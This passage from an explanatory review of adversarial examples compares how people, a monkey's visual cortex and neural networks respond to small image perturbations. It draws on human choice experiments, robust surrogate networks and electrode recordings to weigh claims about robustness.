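Elsayed and colleagues found that people who could look as long as they liked were generally not fooled. In a later version of the cat-and-dog test with no time limit, people misclassified 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the control images, but Veerabadran and colleagues warn that such large changes to the images may have hidden important parts of the animal.

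### Small changes that bias a choice

Veerabadran and colleagues next tested changes of 2 to 16 colour levels, with no time limit. People saw two altered copies of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, both copies might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. A person who saw no difference would choose the "cat" copy half the time.

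They ran three experiments of this kind, each with almost 400 people. On average, people chose the copy the networks favoured 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Even a change of 2 levels had a measurable effect. With a change that small, people followed the attack 52% of the time in the omelette type of experiment, while a network the attack wasn't built on followed it 85.3% of the time.

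When these people had to name what was in a single altered picture, they made few errors, even at 16 levels. The experiments show that human vision responds slightly to some of the same patterns as networks do, which fits the idea that the patterns carry real information about the classes.

Agreement between people and networks can also come from guessing. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often predict which labels a machine had given to strange pictures, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* repeated this kind of test with different pictures and answer choices, and agreement fell almost to chance. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour.

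### Better surrogates fool people more often

Most of the networks in these attacks were ordinary ones. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks as surrogates for human vision. People saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine kinds of animal. Changes with an ℓ2 budget of 30 had little effect when they were built on an ordinary network, but when they were built on an adversarially trained one, about 90% of answers differed from the original class.

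Targeted attacks also worked on people, who chose the attacker's class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. People were still more robust than the networks, typically needing a change about twice as large for the same effect.

However, a budget of 30 is large. It allows a change of about 20 colour levels per value when spread evenly over a 224×224 picture, and an attacker can instead concentrate it on one part of the picture. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, cite earlier work showing that anyone can fool people with an ℓ2 budget above 20 by pasting in another object. Some people who named the new animal may therefore have been right, because the altered picture did show it.

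### Recording from a monkey's brain

Guo and colleagues attacked the brain more directly. They implanted electrodes in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects, and recorded from 21 sites. They couldn't compute gradients through the brain, so they trained a network to predict each site's response and attacked that network instead:

1. Alter pictures to change the network's predicted response as much as possible.
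2. Show the original and altered pictures to the monkey and record the real responses.
3. Retrain the network on those responses, and repeat with new pictures the next day.

Over the last five of the six days, the effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold. To compare brain sites with artificial neurons, the team divided each change in response by how much that site's or neuron's response normally varied across unaltered pictures. The brain sites were about a tenth as sensitive as neurons in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than neurons in two adversarially trained networks.

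The changes were small. The sites responded even to an ℓ2 change of 1, which people detected only 51% of the time when guessing would give 50%. An average change of 4 made a site respond to a picture from its least preferred class as strongly as it normally did to its most preferred class. By comparison, the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 12 in a picture of this size.

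The brain's true sensitivity can only be higher than measured, because the attack on it used an imperfect model, while the attack on the artificial neurons used their exact gradients. But Guo and colleagues recorded from a few sites in one monkey and didn't test whether it misidentified anything. Later processing may correct the errors of individual neurons by combining signals from many of them. Guo and colleagues leave open whether this happens or whether primate vision is less robust than it seems.

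### Does human vision prove that robustness is possible?

Goodfellow argued that it must be possible to classify adversarial examples correctly, because people aren't confused by them. The argument holds for the particular pictures that people have classified correctly, but it doesn't show that people would withstand an attack designed for them.

Nobody can take gradients through a whole human brain, so every attack on people so far has been a transfer attack. As with networks, a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. For example, in the human experiments, an attack that barely worked with an ordinary surrogate changed most answers once the surrogate was adversarially trained.

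The estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues that people would score about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures has the same limitation. Three of the researchers looked at the 2,629 pictures that their best network got wrong, and the estimate assumes that people would get all the others right. The attack had used the network's gradients, not the viewers'. The researchers say the figure doesn't show how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them.

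The comparison also depends on how "fooled" is defined, because people usually decide what the right label is. If a change makes everyone see a road instead of a house, researchers can say either that it fooled everyone or that the picture now shows a road. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports such a case on small pictures, with changes within the standard limit of 8/255. Elsayed and colleagues avoided the problem by using the judgment of people with unlimited time as the right answer, but researchers can't use that method to test whether people with unlimited time are fooled.

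Making a network more robust doesn't necessarily make it classify images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures to which two robust ImageNet networks gave different labels with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks in the study matched people's choices about half of the time, while the majority choice of other people predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

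The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two networks matches each choice. The more informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the others. On the same pictures, 17 other robust networks matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The boundaries between classes are evidently in different places for these networks than for people.

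### What "especially vulnerable" can mean

The evidence doesn't show that depth makes a classifier more vulnerable than any other kind. On the same digits, tree ensembles were easier to fool than a deep network of similar accuracy. On CIFAR-10 pairs, the ordinary network lost 62% of its correct answers under the ℓ∞ attack, while the nearest-neighbour classifier lost 22%. The adversarially trained network lost 21% and was far more accurate than either.

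A more defensible claim is that deep networks with ordinary training are especially vulnerable given their accuracy. They classify photographs better than simpler classifiers can, yet changes that most people would barely notice can remove almost all of that accuracy. They are also much more vulnerable than people to attacks designed using networks. No one knows whether that would still be true if an attacker could compute a person's gradients.
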